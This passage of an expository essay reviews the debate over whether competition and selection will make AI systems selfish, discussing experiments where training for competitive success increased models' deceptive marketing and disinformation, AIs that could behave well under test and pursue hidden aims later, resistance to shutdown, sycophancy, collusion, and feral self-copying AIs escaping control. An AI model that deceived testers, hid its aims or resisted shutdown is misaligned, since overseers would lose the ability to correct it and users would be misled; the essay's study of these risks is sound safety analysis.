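Nine of the ten rates rose. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention its material. After training with text feedback, the model called the case silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone.

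Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. El and Zou report that Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, from under 2 posts in 100 to nearly 5. Their abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. When Llama trained only on winning pitches, it gained 6.3 points in sales and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, well within the variation between repeated runs of the checker.

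The measures are also crude. Any number that was not in the source counted as disinformation, so changing a death toll from 78 to 80 counted, and a harmless invented statistic would too. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 18 of 20 sample messages for most behaviors, and on 16 of 20 for encouraging unsafe acts.

The results also depended on the simulated audience. In the main experiment, its members had short biographies, some borrowed from film characters such as Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism increased again, by averages of 18.0% and 19.3%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%.

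To see whether real people would respond in the same way, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches. The participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. The statistical test probably overstates how certain this result is, because it treats the choices as independent although each person made about 24 of them. The participants also never received the products. In a real shop, some buyers would discover that a pitch was false and complain, and El and Zou acknowledge that feedback from real users might reduce the problem.

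This is evidence for part of the third step of Hendrycks' argument. Training for competitive success can make a model less honest, even when it has instructions to be truthful. It is less clear that the dishonesty caused the success. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by about 40%, but its pitches won barely more often. Llama's social media posts won more often with fewer invented numbers.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) offers another reason for doubt. Language model agents in the study competed in bidding, and they deceived more often than not even before any evolution. When the researchers explicitly allowed deception, GPT-5's bids contained more of it but its win rate did not improve, so selection would not favor the extra deception in such a contest.

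El and Zou's models also had no population of rivals. Both messages that competed during training came from the same model, and the researchers decided what to do with the winning message. So the experiment doesn't test how strong selection will be among AIs in the world.

### Kin selection

Natural selection often produces cooperation. Hendrycks considers the main ways this happens and thinks they could lead AIs to cooperate with one another while leaving humans out.

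In kin selection, an animal helps relatives, who probably carry copies of its own genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection favors this. It favors a gene for helping if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both measured in expected offspring. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to share the gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

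Hendrycks gives the example of a gazelle that sees a lion and shrieks, warning its herd but drawing attention to itself. Suppose the shriek reduces the gazelle's expected offspring by 0.2, and each sibling that hears it gains 0.3. With one sibling nearby, *rb* is 0.15, which is less than 0.2, so selection works against shrieking. With two, *rb* is 0.3 and selection favors it. Unrelated gazelles might benefit too, but they add nothing to *rb*.

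An AI and its exact copy would have a relatedness of 1 in a large, varied population. Selection would then favor giving up 10 units of processing time whenever the copy gained 11. The AI's relatedness to humans would be zero, so kin selection would never favor a sacrifice for them. Hendrycks says that people are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. He states the rule for kin selection backwards, writing that the cost-benefit ratio must be greater than relatedness when it must be smaller. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion about humans, because no sacrifice has a cost-benefit ratio below zero.

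He also predicts that kin selection would make AIs nepotistic toward one another, but Hamilton's rule supports only the narrower prediction that an AI would favor its own copies and close descendants. An AI might be no more related, in Hamilton's sense, to a rival company's AI than to a human. Zero relatedness also removes one reason to help others, but it isn't a reason to harm them.

### Reciprocity

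Unrelated individuals can still cooperate if favors are returned. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives tit-for-tat as an example of direct reciprocity. A tit-for-tat player helps at the first meeting and afterward does whatever its partner did last time.

Suppose you meet such a player, and after each meeting there is a chance *w* that you will meet again. Helping costs you *c*, and your partner's help is worth *b* to you. If you always help, you gain *b* − *c* at every meeting, for an expected total of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). If you never help, you gain *b* once and then nothing. Helping is better when

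*wb* > *c*.

Hendrycks objects to relying on reciprocity for cooperation between AIs and humans. He thinks AIs might reciprocate with humans while the two are about equally capable, but would have little reason to once they were far ahead. He notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have so little to offer. If an AI gives up 1 unit of benefit to help a human whose help is worth 3 in return, cooperation benefits the AI as long as the chance of meeting again is above one third. If the human's help is worth only 0.9, cooperation never benefits the AI, however often they meet.

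But as AIs benefit less from cooperating with humans, they can also give up less by helping them. A superintelligent AI might gain almost nothing from a human's help, yet use even fewer resources to cure that human's illness. It would probably give up more by leaving people the land and energy they use, and that sacrifice would grow as AIs found more uses for both.

Indirect reciprocity works through reputation. People help those who have a record of helping others, so generosity brings in help from third parties. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the condition under which a simple version can hold off free riders:

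*qb* > *c*,

where *q* is the probability of knowing the other individual's reputation. If help is worth twice what it costs, people must know the reputations of more than half of those they meet. Even then, cooperation can collapse. If some members begin helping everyone, including those who never help, free riders can prosper again. Stable cooperation needs norms that let a good member refuse to help a bad one without losing its own reputation.

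### Cooperation across generations of language models

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language model agents would develop such norms. Twelve agents, all running the same model, each began with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the researchers paired the agents at random and made one of each pair the donor. The recipient received double what the donor gave up. No two agents met twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity. But donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round and what the recipient's own partner had given before that, up to three rounds back.

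After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game started again. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, while all five GPT-4o societies became less generous. Results for Gemini 1.5 Flash varied from run to run, and several of its societies improved for a while before cooperation collapsed. In one randomly chosen pair of Claude strategies, the opening donation rose from 40% of the donor's resources in the first generation to 62% in the tenth. In the GPT-4o pair, it fell from 20% to 6%.

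Claude succeeded in three of its five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society may need a certain amount of initial generosity to get started. Chance alone would rank all three successes above both failures in initial generosity one time in ten, so testing the idea would take more runs.

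They also let donors punish a recipient by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude's societies grew richer on average when they had this option, though they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and became much poorer.

These results bear on Hendrycks' claim that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. Every society had the same survival rule, which favored wealthier agents, yet some societies became more generous and others less, so what the agents were like at the start evidently mattered. But the agents' generosity was toward other AIs, as Hendrycks would predict. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents good at cooperating might collude, for example to fix prices.

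Selection may not have caused the changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less so. In terms of Price's equation, the models may have changed the strategies as they passed them on, with selection adding little. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a later experiment with a neutral condition, which removes selection to show any drift from the rewriting alone. Its agents also don't know the rules of their market, so they can't plan around them as the agents in the donation game could.

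### Groups of cooperators

Cooperation can also spread because groups of cooperators do better than other groups, even if each cooperator does worse than its selfish neighbors. Suppose group A has 20 cooperators among its 100 members and group B has 80 among its 100. Each member leaves 10 offspring plus 5 times the share of cooperators in its group, minus one if it is a cooperator, because helping uses up resources.

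In group A, cooperators leave 10 offspring each and selfish members leave 11, so the cooperators' share falls from 20% to 18.5%. In group B, cooperators leave 13 and selfish members leave 14, so the cooperators' share falls from 80% to 78.8%. But group B grows more, so cooperators rise from 50% to 51.7% of the two groups combined. This increase lasts only while the groups remain different. If the groups never mix or re-form, selfish members will eventually take over both.

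Hendrycks thinks group selection would not protect humans, because a group of AIs would do better without people in it unless the people contributed something. Group selection can also make groups more hostile to one another. He gives the example of chimpanzees, which cooperate within their own troop and viciously attack other troops.

Recent simulations suggest that cooperation among AIs is fragile in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games that test whether players will sacrifice for their group. Players contribute to a shared fund in the first game, try to avoid a collective loss in the second, and draw on a shared resource that they can exhaust in the third. Successful strategies spread by imitation. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate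 all three games and everyone ended up worse off. In groups of 4, cooperation partly survived in the shared fund and shared resource games, but not in the collective loss game.

Group selection helps explain the difference. If half of a population cooperates and groups form at random, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of cooperators. Almost every group of 64 will be close to half and half, so there are few mostly cooperative groups to outgrow the selfish ones. These results support Hendrycks' third step more directly than El and Zou's do, because selfish strategies beat cooperative ones without people rewarding selfishness as such. They also show that the outcome depends on how the groups are organized, which people could control.

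Finally, Hendrycks considers whether AIs might treat humans well because morality requires it. He thinks this depends on three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AIs will act on them. Even an AI that wanted to maximize happiness might decide that digital minds could be happy on much less energy than people need, and replace us.

### Hendrycks' remedies

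Hendrycks proposes giving AIs better motives, putting internal limits on what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. He admits that each remedy has flaws and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, which might cover one another's holes.

Hendrycks argues that giving AIs better motives starts with better training objectives. To show how a badly chosen reward can encourage harm, he describes a dog in Paris that received a steak in 1908 for saving a child from the Seine, and soon learned to push children in. Even a good objective could do harm if an AI pursued a single moral theory to the extreme, so he suggests a "moral parliament". The AI would simulate delegates for several theories, in proportion to how likely people think each is to be true, and do what the delegates agree on. Delegates who cared only about total happiness might want to replace humans, but those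 who opposed killing would object. They could compromise by letting people live and making sure they lived well.

A parliament helps only if the AI follows it. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that lowered emissions during official tests, and an AI could similarly behave well until its developers released it. Ofria's digital organisms passed their test in a similar way without understanding anything, so selection can produce this behavior even in AIs that aren't trying to deceive.

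The internal limits would keep working after release. Hendrycks proposes an artificial conscience, a separate module that checks each action an agent is considering and removes the immoral ones. He also hopes that researchers will learn to read an AI's beliefs to tell when it is lying. But he points out that evolution can get around honesty through self-deception. When researchers asked academics whether they were in the top half of their field, 94% said yes, presumably without lying. If an AI sincerely believed that a dangerous plan was safe, researchers reading its beliefs would not detect a lie.

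Hendrycks proposes a "Leviathan" for groups of AIs, a term Thomas Hobbes used for a state strong enough to keep the peace. Many AIs would agree to act together against any one of them that tried to seize power. He bases this on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's argument that humans avoided domination by strong individuals because weaker ones banded together. The plan fails if one AI is stronger than all the others combined. Even if it worked, AIs that had learned to act together could do so against people.

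Hendrycks therefore wants the AIs in a Leviathan to depend on humans, perhaps because their designers built them to need human wellbeing to function. Corals and the algae inside them depend on each other in a similar way. But he concedes that evolution would select against this dependence, since an AI that didn't need people could operate more efficiently.

Hendrycks also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation. Commercial aviation deaths in the United States fell by 95% over about 20 years under a regulator that must approve new aircraft before they fly.

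Rules can change which behavior is profitable, but severe competition may weaken them. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated online markets in which AI sellers could deceive buyers. When the market combined reputations with warranties, deception almost disappeared, even among sellers facing higher fees or heavy debts. In a price war, however, the warranties became less effective, and deception rose to about the same level as in markets that relied on reputation alone. This gives some support to Hendrycks' view that safeguards fail when competition is intense.

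His final recommendations include research on AI safety and unprecedented cooperation among companies and countries to remove the pressure to compete. He also advises against giving AIs rights in the next several decades and against building AIs that can suffer, because either could make it harder to choose which AIs survive. He cites treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as evidence that countries can cooperate. Nuclear weapons, though, require rare materials and large facilities that inspectors can look for, while anyone with a copy of an AI needs only computers to make another.

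## Blind selection, domestication and the reply to Hendrycks

Boudry and Friederich (2024) think Hendrycks is wrong not to distinguish natural from artificial selection. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, and that natural selection usually makes wild organisms selfish. But they argue that people direct AI development, and that a directed process can produce very different traits.

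### Degrees of natural selection

Lewontin's conditions are minimal, and very different processes can meet them. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith compares these processes by placing them in what he calls a Darwinian space. Each dimension is a feature of an evolving population, such as how accurately offspring copy their parents or how far an individual's success depends on its own characteristics rather than luck. Another dimension is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning how often a small change in an organism makes only a small difference to its fitness.

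Wild rabbits are close to a textbook case of natural selection. Mutation and sex keep producing new variants, inheritance is accurate but not perfect, and foxes catch slow rabbits more often than fast ones. Other processes are marginal cases. Empires grow at one another's expense, but they don't have offspring in any clear sense. Most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so selection among them has no new variants to act on.

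Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs from textbook natural selection in several ways. In animals, new variants come from reshuffled genes and from rare copying errors, which repair mechanisms keep to about one in ten billion letters of DNA or fewer. Hendrycks doesn't say whether new variants of AI will come from copying errors or from deliberate changes. Natural selection also proceeds mostly by small steps, while engineers can redesign a system from scratch.

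A rabbit also inherits its genes from only two parents, whereas an AI company can borrow ideas from competitors and published research, so a new model has many ancestors. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection becomes less effective as lineages mix. This is only partly reassuring, because copying between companies makes one line of models less likely to drive out the others, but it also means a harmful feature can spread through all of them. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance between species in a similar way, which makes resistance harder to contain.

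Boudry and Friederich put most weight on direction by intelligent agents. Foresight can influence which variants appear and which ones people keep, and they think the second influence matters more. A breeder who can't control what puppies are like at birth can still decide which of them will breed.

Large, deliberate changes would not by themselves prevent selfishness. In Harris' model, AIs design every new AI, and evolution still favors deception if deceptive AIs get more computing power. The objection to Hendrycks therefore depends mainly on who decides which AIs continue and what those people are looking for.

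### Dogs and the two senses of "natural selection"

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders. In methodical selection, as he called it, a breeder chooses animals with a particular result in mind. In unconscious selection, people keep their best animals without planning to change the breed, but it changes anyway. After showing how far human choices could transform a species, Darwin argued that nature could do the same with nobody choosing.

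Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Animals that escape and choose their own mates have gone feral. Control comes in degrees. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates.

Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions. They vary in temperament, puppies tend to inherit it, and dogs that attack people leave fewer puppies, because people kill them or don't let them breed. Many generations of this selection produced meek, obedient breeds. Breeders who wanted fighting dogs used the same method to produce aggressive ones.

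Boudry and Friederich use dogs to show that Hendrycks means two things by "natural selection". In the broad sense, it is any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, even if somebody is choosing. In the narrow sense, the process must also be blind. Hendrycks's claim that natural selection tends to produce selfishness is false of dogs if he means the broad sense. The claim is plausible in the narrow sense, but he hasn't shown that AI development is blind. He uses the broad sense to argue that selection acts on AIs, then switches to the narrow one to predict what it will produce.

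In an appendix, Hendrycks defends ignoring the difference between natural and artificial selection by quoting Godfrey-Smith, who wrote that artificial selection "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself". Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases. But the results are very different, which is why it matters to someone picking up a puppy whether its parents were dogs or wolves.

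Thousands of years of breeding have not removed the survival instinct that domesticated animals inherited from their wild ancestors. In a 2025 summary of Boudry and Friederich's argument, Boudry points out that dogs still occasionally bite, and that frightened sheep and cattle still struggle. He thinks AI developers can do better than breeders, and that they should aim for AIs that never resist being switched off. But developers may also have something to remove, because they start with a great deal of human writing about wanting to survive.

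### How free the breeders are

Hendrycks anticipates part of this objection in his appendix. He argues that the people who select AIs have little real freedom. A manager may be allowed to choose the safest AI, but the company may not survive if its rivals choose more effective ones. People's choices then reflect competition more than their values. Hendrycks thinks that selecting AIs for competitiveness amounts to natural selection, and that nearly all industrial AI development already works this way.

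Hendrycks can define the term that way, but the definition doesn't help him predict selfishness. Greyhound breeders who prefer slow dogs lose races to those who breed for speed, so competition leaves breeders little choice about which dogs to keep. This competition made greyhounds fast, but it didn't make them want to dominate anyone, and they are generally gentle with people. To predict selfish AIs, he has to show that selfish AIs help their owners win.

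People might favor selfish AIs in some cases. Hendrycks argues that selecting against selfishness could make AIs less fit, while other developers go on building selfish ones that outcompete them. Boudry and Friederich's objection doesn't defeat this argument, because it works even when people make every choice deliberately. But it applies only to some kinds of selfishness. An AI that deceives its owner's customers may earn the owner money, but one that deceives its owner has to avoid discovery, because an owner who finds out has every reason to replace it.

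*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a case in which aligned AIs, whose behavior benefits humans, reproduce less in the short run than self-directed ones. But when AIs help people, people become better able to support AI systems. Selection can then favor a mixture of aligned and self-directed behavior, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either does alone.

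A line of AIs that produces both self-directed and aligned members can outgrow a line that produces only one kind. Suppose, as a made-up example, that self-directed AIs triple in a good year but shrink to a tenth of their number in a bad one, while aligned AIs grow by 20% every year because people look after them. If good and bad years alternate, a purely self-directed line shrinks by 70% every two years and a purely aligned line grows by 44%. A line that produced one self-directed AI for every four aligned ones each year would grow by 53% over the same period.

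The paper also finds that selection favors no alignment at all if "targeting accuracy" falls below a minimum. A much simpler case than the paper's suggests why accuracy matters. Suppose alignment costs an AI 10% of its copies, and people give 30% more copies to every AI they judge to be aligned. If they judge correctly with probability *a*, an aligned AI leaves 1 − 0.1 + 0.3*a* copies on average and a selfish one leaves 1 + 0.3(1 − *a*). The aligned AI leaves more only if people judge correctly more than two-thirds of the time. For any cost *c* and reward *b*, the condition is

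*a* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*b*).

Even perfect judgment is not enough if the reward for a trait is smaller than the disadvantage it brings. Judging was easy for dog breeders, because a dog that bites people usually does so openly.

Hendrycks also warns that it may be too late to select against a trait once people depend on the AIs that have it. He compares this to the internet, which nobody can shut down and redesign to be more secure. Suppose an AI's misbehavior costs a hospital $2 million a year, and replacing the AI would cost $10 million. A hospital that plans four years ahead will keep it. The AI counts as domesticated because people still formally decide whether to keep it, but they keep it because replacing it is expensive. This warning is Hendrycks' best reply to the dog analogy, since it describes how breeders could gradually lose the control that makes domestication work.

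Hendrycks is less convincing when he says that anyone who treats natural selection as negligible must show that it won't occur or that it will be weak. To show that it will be weak, they would have to show that AIs will adapt slowly, that there will be few different ones, and that competition will be mild. Boudry and Friederich don't have to show any of this, because selection can be strong and still favor tameness. People selected strongly against dogs that attacked them, and stronger selection of that kind makes dogs tamer.

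### Many breeders with different aims

The dispute continued in 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, wrote that the comparison with domestic animals gives false reassurance. Boudry answered in a letter and an essay, and they stood by their warning in *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

One of their objections is that nobody controls the breeding of AI as a whole. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company might train a model to be docile, and then a website might adapt it to hold people's attention and a criminal might adapt it to get past security filters. Boudry replies that this is still selective breeding, even if the breeders have different preferences. Medieval farmers had no central breeding program either, and their crops and dogs became more varied as a result. He thinks having a variety of breeders makes it less likely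 that all AIs will become selfish.

This is a good reply for traits that some people want and others don't. A hospital may want a cautious AI and a game studio a bold one, so neither trait would take over. But the hospital and the studio will both keep an AI that appears to do its job well and hesitate to drop one that is hard to replace. The ability to look useful or become indispensable could therefore spread among all kinds of AI, although no breeder set out to produce it.

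Boudry accepts that people may breed harmful AIs, but he attributes the harm to the breeders. He compares them to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive to increase profits. The source of the harm matters because a government can fine or regulate a company that breeds harmful AIs, but it cannot enforce laws against a program that copies itself and is under nobody's control.

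The critics also object that farmers selected for traits such as fur color or the taste of milk, which left animals as easy to control as before, whereas developers select AIs for cognitive ability, and people stay in control because of their advantage in that ability. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Chess is a weak test, though, because a chess program only chooses moves on a board and would play no better if it understood its programmers. An AI that people select for success on long tasks in the world might well do better if it could predict what they will check.

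*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich, arguing that AIs tend to be submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering because people select them for satisfying their users. It warns that people with unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions will find an AI that agrees with them and become more extreme. Hendrycks also predicted that selection would favor AIs that tell users what they want to hear, but he calls such behavior selfish because it helps the AI to spread. Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "selfish". The remaining question is whether a flattering AI would also resist when its users wanted to replace it, and flattery alone gives no reason to expect that.

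### Selfishness that passes the tests

Unlike a dog, an AI might work out what the people selecting it are looking for. Researchers say an AI has situational awareness if it understands what it is, how people trained it and how it affects the world. A selfish AI with situational awareness could behave well during testing and pursue its own aims later.

Boudry and Friederich agree that such an AI would undermine its own domestication, but they think the argument risks being circular. An AI hides selfish aims only if it already has them, and the argument was supposed to explain how AIs would come to have them.

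The charge would be fair if Hendrycks used deception to explain where selfishness comes from. But natural selection explains why some variants spread once they exist. It doesn't have to explain why the first resistant louse had its mutation. Training might likewise happen to leave one AI with a slight preference for staying in use and a tendency not to show it. Boudry himself suggests a possible source of that tendency, since he thinks language models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing. Models could differ in how readily they produce such text, and their successors could inherit the difference.

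Hendrycks argues that if a few AIs in a large population can conceal dangerous traits, people are less likely to switch those AIs off, so concealment should become more common.

This is only half right. Suppose a company has 100,000 AIs, of which 99,000 are harmless, 900 are openly selfish and 100 are secretly selfish. Its test removes 95% of the openly selfish AIs, 10% of the secretly selfish ones and, by mistake, 2% of the harmless ones. That leaves 97,020 harmless, 45 openly selfish and 90 secretly selfish AIs. The secretly selfish AIs have risen from a tenth of the selfish AIs to two-thirds. But selfish AIs overall have become less common, and the secretly selfish ones have fallen slightly as a share of all the AIs, from 0.1% to 0.093%.

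Hidden selfishness can spread only if it has an advantage over harmlessness. A secretly selfish AI might have one if it recognizes tests and avoids innocent mistakes that look suspicious. If the test removed 1% of the secretly selfish AIs and 2% of the harmless ones, the ratio of secretly selfish to harmless AIs would double about every 68 rounds. That would take ten weeks with daily rounds, or 34 years with one round every six months. A secretly selfish AI might also gain resources at others' expense once the testing stopped. So Hendrycks's argument is not circular, but he still has to show that hidden selfishness has such an advantage.

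His evidence from human history supports a weaker claim. He points out that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it. Drawing on Boehm's work, he says that people with aggressive tendencies often restrain themselves when they expect punishment, and they pass the tendencies on. This suggests that selection against a trait can stall once its bearers learn to hide it, but not that the trait will keep growing.

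Boudry and Friederich's other reply is more persuasive. They argue that a deceptive takeover would be Darwinian only if each generation of AIs were slightly more selfish than the last and designers failed to correct this at every stage. They know of no compelling reason to expect that. An AI that became dangerously deceptive in a single jump might cause a catastrophe, but natural selection would not be the cause of its deception.

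Boudry adds that deception seems to lower an AI's fitness, because companies retrain models that show it. He mentions Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies toward better alignment, since newer models score higher on alignment tests. But companies can only correct the deception they notice, and scores could rise either because models behave better or because they have become better at recognizing what the tests measure.

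Müller and colleagues point out that people judge complex AIs by their outward behavior, which can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose an AI fails disastrously once in a million uses. A company that tests it 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, and would need about three million tests for a 95% chance. If people then used the AI 100 million times a day, it would fail about 100 times a day. Tests can miss such failures even if the AI deceives no one, and an AI that behaved differently under test, as Ofria's digital organisms did, could pass any number of tests.

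### Aviation, nuclear power and harm to other people

Companies might release an AI they know is dangerous if they think a competitor would otherwise get ahead. Boudry and Friederich reply that competitive industries can become safer. A market meets Lewontin's conditions, because products vary, new ones resemble old ones, and buyers decide which product lines continue. But if buyers and regulators care about safety, safer products have an advantage.

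Aviation is their main example. Airlines advertise their safety records and investigate every accident, and an airline that neglects safety risks its business. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics expected competition among operators to erode standards. It now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents.

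Aviation and nuclear power became safer for different reasons. Airline passengers risk their own lives, and everyone hears about a crash, so passengers have a strong reason to avoid a dangerous airline. Most buyers of nuclear electricity live far from the reactor, and people nearby are at risk whether or not they buy any. Boudry's 2025 summary says that, apart from the technology's own strengths, fear of radiation was the main reason nuclear power became ever safer. That fear worked largely through politics and regulation, so nuclear power is weak evidence that buyers will demand safety when the danger falls on others.

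Even in aviation, the pressure for safety can fail for a time. Boeing developed the 737 MAX quickly to compete with a new Airbus model, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people before regulators around the world grounded it.

Some dangers from AI, like plane crashes, hurt the company responsible, so a company will probably drop an AI that loses its data or leaks its secrets. Other dangers are more like pollution. An AI that writes convincing fake reviews may be good for the company that uses it and bad for everyone else.

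Suppose a risky AI earns its owner $200 more than a safe one and does $1,000 of damage. An owner who pays for all the damage loses $800 by choosing the risky AI. An owner who pays for only a tenth gains $100, while other people lose $900. The safe AI is more profitable for the owner only if they pay for more than 20% of the damage. Liability laws can raise that share, but they work poorly for catastrophes, because a company worth $1 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage.

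States compete as well, and Boudry argues that even hostile governments don't want AIs that turn on their makers. This is true, but it doesn't rebut Hendrycks' example of the commanders, who also don't want to lose control of their weapons and accept that risk only to avoid defeat.

Hendrycks also uses aviation as a model, but for regulation. He says its rules "are written in blood", because regulators learned from crashes, and he wants rules for AI to come before the accidents. A crash kills hundreds of people at most, and regulators can apply its lessons to the next aircraft. After a sufficiently large AI disaster, there might be no chance to learn.

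Boudry and Friederich name two differences of their own. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, but general AI could cause harm in many more ways, from helping someone make a biological weapon to concentrating political power. Boudry and Friederich concede that this makes AI harder to regulate, but they think it also means that people will test AIs against a wide range of requirements. They see no reason for those tests to favor selfishness.

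The other difference is that developers often can't explain how their systems work. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders knew nothing about DNA for most of history and still domesticated plants and animals. Selection can have a purpose even when nobody understands the mechanism. But they admit that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Farmers could learn from the people who fell ill and plant something else. Correcting the mistake would be harder with an AI that became harmful only after it had spread everywhere.

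### Domesticated AIs and feral ones

Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because the word refers only to who controls reproduction. AIs that an army selected for killing as efficiently as possible would be domesticated and extremely dangerous. Some dogs, such as the American Bully XL, can injure or kill people even though breeders controlled every mating. Boudry and Friederich object to one explanation of how AIs might become dangerous, and Friederich remains worried about others.

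They also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs might come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AIs will eventually get loose, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose.

A feral AI would be hard to eliminate. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare imperfect attempts to control evolving AI with antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry accepts the comparison but expects an arms race that neither side wins. He points out that computer viruses have competed with antivirus software for decades without causing a catastrophe, and that well-behaved AIs could help hunt down feral ones.

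Boudry and Friederich's own account of selection weakens this comparison. They list computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because most of them don't mutate. Human programmers usually have to write the next virus, so we can learn little from decades of experience with viruses about programs that could improve by evolving. Boudry also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, but parasites need their hosts, and a feral AI might need only electricity and computers.

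An escaped AI's ancestry might provide some protection. A reader of Boudry's essay commented that feral dogs still behave much like dogs because their traits come from animals that people bred. An escaped AI would also start with whatever traits its developers had given it. This would help most in the early generations, before selection among the escaped copies had much effect.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that evolution would be blind even among AIs that escaped human control. Intelligent AIs could plan their own development, and they find it odd that minds far superior to ours would submit to such a clumsy process. They also see a long trend toward planning, as people have taken control of their own fertility, their livestock and much of their culture. But in a society of competing AIs like the one Hutter imagined, planning by individuals does not give anyone control over the result. Companies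 plan carefully, and many still go bankrupt. Human control can even start new rounds of blind selection, as it did when parents treated their children for lice and the lice evolved resistance.

The two sides are closer on policy than on theory. Boudry thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating AI agents outright, although he considers warnings of imminent disaster overblown. Müller and colleagues want immediate regulation. They appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

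Anyone enforcing such rules would have to know when an AI had moved from human-controlled breeding to an open ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, consider this distinction useful but hard to govern without measurable thresholds. They propose adding an evolvability assessment to existing risk management, so that regulators have a reproducible way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

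## Whether present AI systems vary, inherit and reproduce

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that a feral population of competing AIs would be dangerous. How close present systems are to forming one depends on how fully they meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and unequal reproduction, and on who does the copying. The conditions describe a population of individuals, and it isn't obvious what counts as an individual in software.

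### What counts as an individual

A company can store a language model's weights in a file and run thousands of copies of the model at once. If we count the file as the individual, GPT-4o is one individual however many people are talking to it.

The individual could also be a fine-tuned derivative, made by training an existing model a little further on new data, or a running agent, meaning the weights together with the agent's instructions, tools and stored memories. Two agents with the same weights can behave differently. Shao and colleagues found that an agent's saved strategies made it refuse far fewer harmful requests.

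Whether AI systems vary, inherit and reproduce depends partly on whether the unit is the model or the agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents evolved for 80 rounds while the underlying model stayed the same. If someone copies an agent's weights but not its memory, the copy is a full descendant of the model but only a partial descendant of the agent. The agent is probably the best unit for questions about values, because its behavior depends on all of its parts. Most of the data, though, are about published weight files.

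### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest collection of published models is on Hugging Face, where developers share models that others can download and modify. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, gathered the records of 1.86 million models there and used the links between them to draw family trees.

One tree starts with a language model from IBM's Granite series and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model has 18 children, of which five are fine-tuned versions and 13 are quantized, meaning their weights are rounded to make the file smaller. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own.

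To measure heredity, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as its DNA. The metadata is a short structured record of details such as the model's license, task and supported languages. They compared the words in these records, giving more weight to rare words, and found that fine-tuned models resemble their relatives much more than they resemble random models.

Laufer and colleagues also found that sibling models resemble one another more than they resemble their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. Suppose a model has 100 recorded traits and each child changes five of them at random. Each child differs from its parent in five traits and from a sibling in nearly ten. If developers instead make the same five changes every time, the siblings match one another but still differ from the parent in five traits. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation among these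 models is fast and has a direction.

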